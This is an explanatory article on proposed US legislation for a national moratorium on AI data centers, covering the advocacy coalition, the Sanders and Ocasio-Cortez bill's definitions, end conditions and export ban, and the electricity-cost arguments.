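# Proposals for a US national moratorium on new AI data centers

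## What is being proposed and how the idea reached Congress

A national moratorium on AI data centers is a proposed federal law that would stop companies from building the large computing sites where they develop and run artificial intelligence (AI). Environmental groups first asked Congress for a nationwide halt in late 2025. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, announced a bill to impose one. Congress has not passed it. The freeze would last until Congress enacts laws on AI safety, the position of workers and the effects of data centers. Supporters' goals range from lower electricity bills to slower progress in AI.

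### Inside an AI data center

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers, together with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. The computers sit in racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. They do most of their work on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing behind AI, reports in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. It says a rack in a data center that does no AI work commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

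AI sites need elaborate cooling because of that density. Air cannot carry the heat away fast enough, so operators run liquid coolant through metal plates fixed to the chips, pass the heat on to water and release it outdoors. One common design evaporates the water in a cooling tower. Another uses fans to blow outside air over refrigeration coils, which lets the operator reuse much more of the water. A site's water consumption therefore depends heavily on the design its owner picks.

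The industry usually measures the size of a data center by its electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW). Overhead figures from Epoch AI imply that, at peak operation, about 41 percent of that power goes to the GPUs, the chips that do the calculating. About 30 percent goes to the rest of the servers and the network equipment, and the remaining 29 percent to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. These shares are based largely on the specifications of a single Nvidia system, and real sites will differ.

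OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest projects, will need about as much electricity as Seattle uses. Epoch AI estimates that its construction and equipment will cost $32 billion. It will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database have a combined power capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling and other overhead, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

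### Training, inference and the supply of compute

Owners use these machines for training and inference. In training, the computers produce or improve a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numerical settings as they work through data. In inference, they run a finished model to answer a user's question or complete a task sent by a program. Inference used to look like the lighter load per request, but that has changed. Mytton (2026) explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that "reasoning" models generate far more text for each task, and that AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps) can turn one request into a long series of calls to the model. Much of the hardware can do either job, so a law that blocks a new data center blocks capacity for both.

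Training and inference both require compute, which can mean either the stock of AI chips available or the number of arithmetic operations, called FLOPs, spent on a task. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took around 500 trillion trillion FLOPs, which would take a 2024 iPad Pro about 400,000 years. The compute used to train frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at a given time, has grown about fivefold a year. Developers pay for it because models trained with more compute have generally turned out better. Researchers also keep finding methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations, so people disagree about how much a shortage of compute would slow the field, though hardly anyone thinks it would make no difference.

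Chips, buildings and electricity each limit how fast the stock of compute can grow.

In 2025, the bottlenecks in chip supply were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also estimates that a significant upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years, and it reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026.

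Buildings can go up faster than that, though construction times vary widely. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to a working site at under two years for the largest projects. xAI reportedly finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. A 2025 estimate for Meta's Hyperion, a project of more than 1.5 GW, was four to five years.

Electricity is a different kind of limit, because the United States has a good deal of it overall but developers struggle to get a gigawatt to one site. Many therefore build their own gas plants beside the servers. Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5 percent of US generation, but it would be about half of generation in France and 90 percent in the United Kingdom. The International Energy Agency found in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that data centers' electricity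 demand rose 17 percent that year, even as the bottlenecks tightened.

A construction freeze limits buildings directly, but chips and electricity only indirectly. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, so a freeze that covered only new buildings would still let owners add computing capacity by replacing the chips in existing ones.

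OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data center capacity in 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, forecast internally that it would reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. A freeze would interrupt growth on that scale.

### From an environmental letter to a bill about AI

The campaign began in October 2025, when Food & Water Watch, a national environmental advocacy group, called for a full halt to data center approval and construction. The group believes it was probably the first national organization to do so. On December 8 it repeated the demand in a letter to Congress signed by more than 230 organizations. Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) lists Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Physicians for Social Responsibility among the signatories. Most of the others were local climate, conservation and anti-nuclear groups, and some were progressive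 political organizations. No group devoted mainly to AI safety signed.

The letter, published as Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), lists harms under five headings, which cover electricity consumption, water, climate change, power prices and job losses. It supports the last with an AI executive's forecast about entry-level office work, so the case for a moratorium included concerns about AI itself from the start, though they came last. The signatories wanted the halt to last "until adequate regulations can be enacted". Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch made much the same argument on public radio, saying that the country should pause and let regulation catch up (Brady, 2025, *Environmental groups call for a moratorium on data center construction*).

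Sanders took up the demand eight days later, on December 16, but gave almost entirely different reasons for it. Davidson (2025) noted in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* that Sanders was probably the first member of Congress to back a national halt. He talked about unregulated AI, employment and children's development, and Davidson noted that he did not mention the climate. According to Common Dreams, he also talked in his video about people who turn to AI for emotional support and lose touch with one another. He said the moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up". Representatives Maxwell Frost of Florida and Pramila Jayapal of Washington later supported the idea, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a news report that Sanders's office reposted.

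On February 23, 2026, Sanders responded to the Denver mayor's announcement of a city data center moratorium with a statement that combined environmental and AI concerns. In Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity costs. He added the loss of tens of millions of jobs and the fear of some AI experts that the technology could become smarter than humans and "escape human control". On March 4, Food & Water Watch published a long report, *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers*. In the announcement, Food & Water Watch's *Comprehensive Report Details Case for Nationwide Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026), the group cited moratorium and related bills in about a dozen state legislatures as signs of what it called a national awakening.

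Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill on March 25, and Sanders introduced it in the Senate the same day as S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Its opening findings differ greatly from the argument in the December letter. Nearly all sixteen are warnings about AI or calls to regulate or pause it, from people such as Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Only one deals with the electricity that a data center uses. The environmental demands come later, among the conditions for ending the freeze. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the legislation "would slow down the development of AI". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the strategy as an attempt to link data centers, the part of AI that people can see in their towns, with the technology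 as a whole.

The environmental coalition had grown by June 11, when Food & Water Watch sent Congress a second letter, this time from more than 520 organizations. Its press release, *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), gives the number of states as 47 in the headline and 48 in the text. The same day, Food & Water Watch helped launch the Stop Data Centers Coalition to share money, members and advice among state and local campaigns, Common Dreams reported.

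Ocasio-Cortez introduced the companion bill, H.R. 9442, in the House on June 24 with nine cosponsors. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) repeats most of the March announcement, but lists "long-term economic and social stability" among the things that safe AI must not threaten, where Sanders's office had listed "the future of humanity". The change may mean little, since she still spoke of an "existential harm" from AI in the same release.

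The other event was a call for a national AI data center moratorium by Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, at a session on electricity bills. Siegel's *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (2026) describes him as the most powerful Democrat with authority over energy and environmental matters to support one. He gave the same reasons as the December letter. He wanted the halt to last until there was a way to keep data centers from damaging the country's "air, water, and power bills", according to his full remarks in House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026). He did not mention the dangers of AI or the bill that Ocasio-Cortez introduced that day, and he was not among its first cosponsors.

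A week later the idea still had little support in Congress. Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, reported that Pallone's own committee was about to vote on data center energy legislation but was not considering a moratorium.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3. Data centers were also on the ballot directly, and Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, counted 41 measures in 10 states. MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*, which counts jurisdictions rather than measures, reports that voters approved restrictions in virtually all of 40, based on preliminary results. Sanders cited these votes when he wrote "National data center moratorium now", but they were local votes on local projects and so are weaker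 evidence of support for a federal freeze than he suggested. Business Standard's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona went further and called for a pause in AI development itself.

On November 17, Food & Water Watch hosted a press conference outside the Capitol, where current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Chellie Pingree of Maine cited energy prices, the grid, air and water. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, an original cosponsor, accused the White House of being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI". Two members-elect, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, also called for the moratorium.

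### What exactly would stop

The scope of the proposed freeze changed during these months. In December 2025 the groups asked Congress to stop the approval and construction of all new data centers, which, read literally, would include sites that store email or mine cryptocurrency. In June 2026 they asked for a halt to new "hyperscale" data centers. The term usually refers to the very large sites of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but Food & Water Watch set no size threshold in its announcement and called the same demand an "AI data center moratorium" in the headline. The bill covers AI data centers, which it defines as those used for AI models at scale or those with a combination of size and technical features, including the high power per rack that distinguishes AI equipment.

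The bill covers a narrower range of sites than the December letter, but it would also bar companies from upgrading existing AI data centers, while both letters dealt with new ones.

Which version makes sense depends on the purpose of the freeze. A household that shares a grid with a large cryptocurrency mine has the same complaint as one near an AI data center. For someone worried about AI, the mine is irrelevant, but an existing data center about to receive a new generation of chips matters a great deal.

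### Three aims for one policy

Limiting local and environmental harm is the oldest of the aims and has the most signatures behind it. Pallone's version focuses almost entirely on this aim. Success would mean improvements in electricity bills, water supplies, noise and emissions, whatever the computers are used for. A freeze is least obviously necessary for this aim, since Congress could in principle write rules on who pays for new power lines or how a site cools its servers while construction continues. Supporters of a halt respond that construction is moving faster than rule-making.

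That answer already relies on another aim, gaining time to legislate. Jones wanted time for regulations to catch up, and Sanders wanted the same for democracy. The time would help only if Congress used it. A freeze could keep companies from finishing projects before the rules for them exist. It could also give an industry that wants to build again a reason to accept legislation it might otherwise fight. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez did not spell out this second effect when they announced the bill, but it follows because only a new law could end the freeze.

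The most ambitious aim is to slow AI itself, and Sanders's office stated it openly in March. The measure of success is how much compute developers have for training and inference, and how quickly their models become more capable as a result. Cleaner air in Virginia would not count as progress toward this aim, nor would canceling a project in Ohio if the same chips ran in another state or country.

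A policy can serve one of these aims well and another badly. If a company builds a data center with its own clean power, recycles its cooling water and wins the consent of the nearby town, residents have little left to object to, but the site adds as much computing power as a dirtier one would. The aims also imply different times for lifting the freeze. On Pallone's terms, construction could resume once the country had found a way to protect its air, water and power bills, even if Congress had done nothing about AI. Under the bill, construction could not resume until Congress had acted on AI.

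## What the moratorium bill would do

S. 4214 is a short bill before the U.S. Congress. Its findings impose no duties. Section 3 defines an AI data center, halts the construction and upgrading of such centers, sets the terms for lifting the halt, and requires reports from the Energy Department. Section 4 bans certain exports of computer hardware. The bill's effect depends heavily on a few words it does not define.

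### Which sites the freeze would cover

The bill defines an AI data center as a set of buildings and equipment that is on one site or connected sites, has a common owner or operator, and meets at least one of two tests.

The use test covers anything "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". Development includes training, and operation includes inference. The test has no minimum size, and the bill does not define "at scale".

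The equipment test, which does not mention AI, covers a site with a power capacity or peak load above 20 MW if it also has one of two features. Either it is designed to deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack, or its cooling system brings liquid to individual components or submerges the hardware in liquid. A conventional system that uses chilled water to cool the air in the room would not count.

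The bill counts adjacent sites under common control as one, so a company could not avoid the 20 MW threshold by splitting a 45 MW campus into three buildings under separate subsidiaries. The phrase "otherwise connected sites" is vaguer. It may or may not include buildings miles apart that share a training run over fiber-optic cable.

A hypothetical 15 MW cluster built solely to train AI models would be too small for the bill's equipment test, so whether the freeze applied would depend on the phrase "at scale". Epoch AI's figures for racks and overhead imply that 15 MW would run fewer than 8,000 GPUs. Most people would probably call that large, in which case the freeze would apply. But the bill sets no threshold in chips, megawatts or FLOPs, so a university building a 2 MW cluster could not tell from the text whether it had to stop.

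The freeze would apply to a 30 MW cloud site with liquid cooling that rents out computers for databases and payroll systems and does very little AI work, because the site is above 20 MW and has the specified cooling. Proving that the computers never run an AI model would not exempt it.

A 100 MW site full of air-cooled racks drawing 10 kilowatts each would not meet the equipment test, despite being more than three times as large. It could keep expanding unless it met the use test by running AI at scale. But the bill refers to "a single server rack", which, read literally, might mean that one rack position with a 20-kilowatt supply would bring the whole site under the freeze.

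Summaries that mention only the power threshold misrepresent these cases. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), described the bill as a halt on data centers with a power demand of 20 MW or more. By that description, the 15 MW training cluster would be exempt and the 100 MW air-cooled site would have to stop, but both conclusions are probably wrong.

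### The objection about ordinary cloud computing

Critics are concerned about sites like the 30 MW one. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge argues in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that the features in the equipment test also appear in data centers for general business and cloud computing. She writes that AI accounted for about a quarter of all data center workloads in 2025. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, made the broader claim that a moratorium "would limit internet capacity" and slow critical services, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026).

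The evidence on rack power supports Purser. In 2026, Bizo and Davis of Uptime Institute, a data center standards body, asked operators about the densest rack at their site. That rack was between 20 and 49 kilowatts at 26 percent of sites and 50 kilowatts or more at another 13 percent. So 39 percent of sites had at least one rack at or above the bill's threshold, up from 32 percent a year earlier. Many of these sites are presumably below 20 MW, so they would fall outside the equipment test. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, identify business computing as a key reason racks are becoming denser.

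Liquid cooling is a better sign of AI work than the 20-kilowatt figure. Davis (2026), in *Liquid cooling will not outgrow its high-density niche*, reports that operators overwhelmingly use it where air cooling is no longer practical, and that manufacturers have designed it mainly for AI training hardware. So most of the overreach seems to come from the 20-kilowatt figure. The drafters could raise it considerably and still cover the newest AI sites, where a standard Nvidia rack draws over 100 kilowatts.

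The coalition's claim is harder to accept as stated. The freeze would not shut down any existing site, so banks and hospitals would keep their current capacity. They could also expand in data centers that meet neither test. The shortage the coalition describes would come later, if demand for ordinary computing exceeded what those sites could supply.

Another bill defines data centers in terms more specific to AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) refers to dense clusters of GPUs and similar chips used for AI, to electricity, cooling or water needs created by AI work, and to an owner's public claims to provide AI computing. The 30 MW cloud site would probably fall outside that definition. But applying it requires somebody to establish what the computers are doing, whereas an inspector can check a power rating and look for cooling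 pipes.

### What would have to stop

From the day the bill became law, the construction or upgrading of an AI data center could not "commence or proceed". The word "proceed" means the ban would stop work on half-finished buildings as well as future projects, even if the owner had every permit and crews were on site. The bill does not exempt projects already approved or under way, and it has no winding-down period and no exception for military sites, government laboratories or hospitals.

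Troutman Pepper Locke advised companies to consider who would pay for idle workers, stored equipment and extended insurance coverage if a moratorium interrupted a project. The firm also cites Oldham County, Kentucky, where an early draft of a moratorium exempted applications already filed. The county removed the exemption, and a developer that had applied to build a 100 MW site gave up the project. S. 4214 would go further by also stopping work that had already begun.

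"Upgrading" is harder to interpret because the bill does not define it. The bill's definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks, which suggests that changing the machines inside one would count as upgrading it, but it is unclear how much change would be needed.

The freeze would probably allow a site to replace a failed chip with an identical one, since that is a repair in the ordinary sense of the word. It is less clear whether the site could install a faster chip if the manufacturer has stopped selling the original, because the site would then gain computing power from what its owner regards as maintenance.

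Most people would call replacing thousands of working chips with a newer generation an upgrade. A data center's owner could still argue that Congress meant upgrades to the building and its power supply, since operators replace servers all the time. The heading of section 3 slightly supports this argument, because it mentions only the "construction of new" data centers. But the operative sentence is much stronger evidence against it, because it covers upgrading "new or existing" ones.

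It is hardest to tell whether the freeze applies when an owner adds racks to a finished hall. The hall may already have enough electricity and cooling, so the owner can increase the site's computing capacity without building anything or improving existing machines. The work could be described as the last stage of construction, an upgrade or normal use of the hall. The definition mentions server racks, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that the freeze applies.

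The sponsors have described the bill's effect on existing data centers in different ways. Their summary, *Section by Section*, refers to the "construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects", which leaves out existing sites. In June the office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez described a ban on the "expansion of existing data centers". Adding racks might count as expansion, but putting newer chips in the same racks would not, in the usual sense of the word. The difference matters most to people who want the freeze to limit compute. The bill does not direct any agency to write regulations on this question, so the courts might have to decide it.

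### How the freeze would end

The freeze has no end date. It would last until Congress enacted one or more laws that met a list of conditions, and one of those laws would also have to end the moratorium in express terms. The laws would have to "ensure" the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release. They must be safe and effective and must not threaten the health and well-being of working families, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity".
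- Workers benefit from the economic gains of AI and robotics. This includes policies to prevent job displacement and a way to share the companies' wealth with the public.
- AI data centers built or upgraded after the freeze do not increase consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. Affected communities can approve or reject them, and they receive no government subsidy. They create union jobs with prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which are collective agreements on the terms of work for a whole building project.

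Congress would have to meet all of these conditions. If it created a strict licensing system for frontier models but did nothing about union labor, the freeze would stay in place. Some of the conditions are results that a law cannot guarantee. Congress can tax AI companies or pay for retraining, but it cannot be sure that AI will displace nobody. The approval requirement covers "artificial intelligence products" of any size, so read literally, it would apply even to a chess program.

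The bill does not assign any agency or court to decide whether new laws meet the listed conditions. In practice, Congress would decide that when it wrote the provision ending the moratorium, and a later Congress could drop the conditions.

Purser calls the list "a progressive policy grab bag" and argues that tying so many problems to one measure makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. That is a serious problem for supporters who share only one of the bill's aims. Someone worried mainly about dangerous AI, for example, would have to wait for an agreement on utility bills. But the breadth also gives each part of the coalition a reason to support the bill.

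### Reports, inspections and the missing penalty

The Secretary of Energy would have to publish a report every quarter with information on each AI data center, including existing ones that the freeze left running. The reports would cover:

- water and energy use, infrastructure needs, greenhouse gas emissions and air quality at the edge of the site;
- wastewater, waste heat, cooling chemicals and noise;
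- wages, benefits, and the number of temporary and permanent jobs;
- the financial vehicles behind the site, and its agreements on land, utilities and dealings with government.

The list does not include the number or type of chips, the models a site runs, or the compute used for training. Residents and environmental groups would learn much more from these reports than people tracking AI progress, who would have to estimate computing power from electricity use.

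Each report would also have to include a certification that the data center has not used any federal, state or local subsidy. That statement would be false for many existing sites. Troutman Pepper Locke counted 38 states that offer tax incentives for data centers. The bill has no alternative entry for a site that has accepted them.

The Secretary could issue subpoenas, require written answers, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance. But the bill sets no fine, prison term or other penalty for a company that keeps building, so enforcement would have to rely on permits and other laws.

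### The ban on hardware exports

Section 4 would take effect on the same day as the freeze. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of "computing infrastructure hardware" for AI use to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the US freeze. The ban would also cover reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

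The bill's definition of hardware includes semiconductors and any product that contains an integrated circuit, which covers even an ordinary laptop. But the ban applies only to hardware intended for an AI data center, or for training or deploying AI models at scale. The bill does not require a chip to be advanced, although the sponsors' summary refers to "advanced AI chips".

Senator Bernie Sanders's office presented the ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to build an AI that "destroys the planet". The sponsors also offer it as an answer to the worry that companies would build the same data centers abroad.

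Few governments could be confident of qualifying for American chips. Their laws would need to be comparable to a list that includes union jobs and an end to subsidies. The United States itself would not yet have passed the laws on that list when the bill was enacted. The bill has no waiver for allies. Purser objects that many of the conditions have nothing to do with AI safety, and that the United States would be using its influence over the chip supply to push its labor and environmental priorities on unwilling partners. The Commerce Department could soften the requirement by reading "comparable" loosely. Under a strict reading, even the country with the tightest regulation of frontier models could lose access to American chips because it subsidized its data centers.

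The bill's definition of an AI data center applies only "in this section", meaning section 3, but section 4 uses the term without defining it. If officials applied section 3's definition to section 4, the ban could cover ordinary servers being shipped to a liquid-cooled cloud site in another country.

The export ban also has no end clause. To lift the freeze, a law would have to terminate "the moratorium under this subsection", which covers only construction and upgrading. Unless Congress also repealed the export ban in section 4, American companies could resume building at home while countries without comparable laws remained subject to the ban. That may be deliberate, since it would keep pressure on other governments, but the sponsors' summary does not mention it.

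### The House and Senate texts

H.R. 9442, as Ocasio-Cortez introduced it, matches the Senate text word for word in the definition, the halt, the reporting duties and the export ban. The findings are also the same, including an estimate of Elon Musk's wealth "as of the date of introduction", although the House bill was introduced three months later. LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026), an entry in a legislation-tracking database, also lists the two bills as the same. The conditions for ending the freeze still include the phrase "the future of humanity", which Ocasio-Cortez's office left out of its June announcement.

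The Senate sent its version of the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, while the House sent its version to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls. LegiScan lists 15 sponsors for the House bill, all Democrats, including five who joined after its introduction.

The sponsors' summary has caused more confusion than any difference between the bills. In *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the Washington Examiner quoted the summary's sentence about "all new AI data center projects" as legislative text, but that sentence appears in neither bill. Someone who relied on it could conclude that existing data centers could still be upgraded, which both bills forbid.

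## The environmental and consumer case for a freeze

Environmental and consumer groups argue that companies are committing the country to power plants, power lines and tax breaks before governments have settled the terms, and that only a national moratorium would give governments time to settle them. This argument does not depend on AI posing a danger to humanity.

### The groups behind it

Food & Water Watch organized both letters to Congress, but many of the groups that joined it had started out working on other issues. Americans for Financial Reform campaigns for stricter regulation of banks and markets, Good Jobs First tracks public subsidies to companies, and Honor the Earth is an Indigenous environmental group. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth signed both letters.

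Eight organizations sit on the coordinating committee of the Stop Data Centers Coalition, according to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026). They are Food & Water Watch, GreenLatinos, MediaJustice, the climate group Third Act, the progressive political group Our Revolution, and state groups from Indiana, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. The Indiana group, Citizens Action Coalition, has helped residents block at least a dozen projects in the state.

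The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies, has developed much of the policy reasoning for a freeze. In *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy*, the institute thanks a Food & Water Watch policy director for help with its federal recommendations.

### From local fights to a national halt

The case for a freeze starts with the speed of the industry's growth. Wenonah Hauter, founder of Food & Water Watch, says the industry has caught political and community leaders "completely off guard". Congress had done little by December 2025. FedScoop's *Environmental groups to Congress* mentions two recent bills that would only have ordered studies, one of liquid cooling and the other of data centers' effects on rural areas. In June 2026 Lee Zeldin, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, said he would not set national requirements for data centers,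 according to Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026).

The groups also fear that the next federal law will loosen environmental rules, which is one reason an offer of permit reform does not persuade them. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Irreversible Harm,' 100+ Groups Urge Congress* (2026) describes an April letter in which nearly 120 organizations opposed Republican plans for faster permits. They said the plans would weaken the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and two other major environmental laws.

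Data center developers generally need local land-use approval, and states sometimes hold them to the rules. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), for example, praises Maryland's utility regulator for refusing to exempt a data center from the state's emission rules. Greenpeace USA's *Data centers are making you pay for Big Tech’s boom* (2026) therefore goes too far when it describes a race to build with "next to no rules". It is more plausible that case-by-case approval misses harm that builds up across a whole grid or river basin.

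The groups worry about delay because power plants last for decades. Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that a Louisiana utility plans its first new gas plants in 50 years to supply one Meta data center. Utilities in Georgia, the Carolinas and Virginia plan 20 GW of new gas plants by 2040, mostly for data centers. The report also cites a Reuters finding about PJM, the largest US grid operator, whose territory stretches from Washington, D.C., to Chicago. Plant owners there postponed or canceled 60 percent of the scheduled retirements of oil, gas and coal plants in 2025. The new plants are better evidence of long-term dependence on fossil fuels, since an owner who postpones an old plant's retirement can still close it a few years later. Food & Water Watch estimates that servers last about five years, so customers may still be paying for a plant long after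 the servers it powered have been scrapped.

A single town can do little to prevent this. It may not know which company it is dealing with. Residents of St. Charles, Missouri, for example, fought a proposal called Project Cumulus without ever learning who would use the site. A town can sign a community benefits agreement, a contract in which the developer promises benefits such as local jobs, but the AI Now Institute warns that such a contract covers only one project and that a few residents may make concessions without everyone else's consent. People elsewhere on the same grid have no part in the deal, although the data center may raise their bills too.

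Towns do have the power to refuse a data center. St. Charles imposed a one-year moratorium, and Food & Water Watch describes several other local victories. But a refusal may only move the project. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it would still affect the air and water of the same people.

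Supporters of a freeze say counties face a collective action problem when they negotiate with data center companies. If two neighboring counties both want a data center to pay full property tax and recycle its water, but only one insists, the company can build in the other. The county that insisted then gets no tax revenue from the project, though its residents may still pay higher power prices. Each county therefore has a reason to settle for less than it wants. A national halt would prevent the company from building elsewhere in the United States.

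A national moratorium would also cover federal land, which has become a separate worry. Gladstone's *160+ Groups to Congress* (2026) quotes the complaint that the industry sees public lands as "a way around growing opposition". Two weeks later, 115 groups asked for an immediate moratorium covering only those lands (Common Dreams, *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

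The collective action argument is a good reason not to rely on local freezes, but it supports a lasting national minimum standard more directly than it supports a pause. The AI Now Institute wants the pause to give states, local governments and utility regulators time to write their own rules, and it would bar federal law from overriding stricter local ones. Unless Congress also set a minimum, a state with weak rules would become the most attractive place to build when the freeze ended. The moratorium bill largely avoids this problem because its conditions for ending the freeze require federal law.

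The final step in the argument is that governments would write the rules before companies built more data centers. There is a small precedent in Ohio, where in July 2025 the utility AEP Ohio ended a moratorium on connecting new data centers to its grid as it moved to separate rates for them. New York's governor has similarly paused state environmental permits for data centers of at least 50 MW for up to a year while officials identify possible new rules. The environmental law group Earthjustice wants the state to use that time to make future data centers pay for their own energy.

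### What the electricity figures show

The demand estimate that the groups cite most comes from the federal Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. According to Food & Water Watch, it shows that US data centers could use 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, or 12 percent of national electricity demand. Greenpeace USA reports that demand could double or triple from a base of 4.4 percent, which makes 12 percent the top of the range. The estimate dates from 2024 and covers all data centers, including those that do no AI work. It supports the claim that demand is growing fast, but not any claim about who will pay for the growth.

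Food & Water Watch reports that average residential electricity prices rose 31 percent from 2020 to 2025, compared with 4 percent in the previous five years. The increase coincided with the data center boom, but prices in general also rose much faster after 2020, and a national average does not show how much of the increase came from data centers rather than fuel costs, storm repairs or the replacement of old lines. The December letter blamed data centers for most of a 21.3 percent rise between 2021 and 2024, but the rise alone does not establish its cause.

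Large new customers can lower other people's bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs. Food & Water Watch uses the same reasoning when it warns of a "death spiral", in which large users leave the grid and the remaining customers must cover the cost of its lines. Whether a new data center raises or lowers a household's bill depends on how much the utility must build for it and how the regulator divides the cost.

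Figures that trace particular costs to data centers are more useful. Food & Water Watch's *No More New Data Centers!* (2025) cites an analysis of the PJM grid which found that families are paying $4.3 billion for infrastructure approved in 2024 solely to power data centers. If that is right, regulators there are passing on to families costs they could have charged to the companies.

### Would charging data centers the full cost be enough?

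One reply to the PJM figure is that regulators can make data centers, rather than households, pay for the equipment that serves them and let construction continue. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) comes close to this position. It calls for binding state protections for ratepayers and more disclosure by companies, and mentions the Ratepayer Protection Act, a House bill. It accepts that a local pause can give officials time, but argues that the pause achieves little unless they use it to gather data and negotiate.

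A cost-based tariff, which charges each kind of customer according to what it costs the system, could address much of the lock-in problem. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and a gas plant for one data center and plans to recover the money evenly over 40 years. If the data center closes after ten years, the other customers have to pay the remaining $750 million, ignoring interest. A contract could instead require the owner to provide security in advance and pay the balance on leaving. Greenpeace USA's warning about "stranded assets", equipment no longer needed by the customer it was built for, would then be much weaker.

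In March, large technology companies signed a nonbinding agreement at the White House to pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure. Experts quoted in a WIRED article republished by Mother Jones called the agreement largely symbolic and said some of its main aims were largely beyond the control of either the companies or the White House. Sanders told reporters that voters need far more than voluntary assurances, according to the Los Angeles Times. Brookings also wants enforceable requirements, so the dispute here is over whether construction should stop while governments write them.

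Food & Water Watch argues that a company can cover its own costs and still raise other people's bills. When new demand forces a grid to run more expensive plants, the market price rises for every buyer. The group says the same is true of data centers that bring their own power. If a company takes over an existing plant, the grid loses that supply. If it buys the output of a new wind farm, that electricity can no longer help to close an old coal plant. The wind farm example is weaker because it assumes that somebody else would have paid to build the farm.

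The group also cites an estimate by the utility Exelon that exempting one 480 MW data center beside a power plant from grid charges would cost residential customers $121 million a year, or $25.57 per household. Exelon earns money from grid charges, so it has an interest in the result. Even if the estimate is accurate, it supports refusing the exemption, which a regulator can do without halting construction.

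On household bills alone, the case for charging data centers the full cost is strong. Where power is scarce, regulators would need to require both new generation and fair charges before approving projects. The Ohio case suggests that a utility can do some of this with a local pause. But a tariff does nothing about noise, diesel fumes or a falling water table, which the coalition regards as reasons for a halt in their own right. Hauter says nobody has yet determined "if – not how" the industry can operate safely, and a better tariff addresses only how.

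### What would end the freeze

The coalition's letters do not specify which regulations would be "adequate" to end the halt, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth signed on to that wording. Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to Congress* (2025) quotes the letter without adding a condition of its own.

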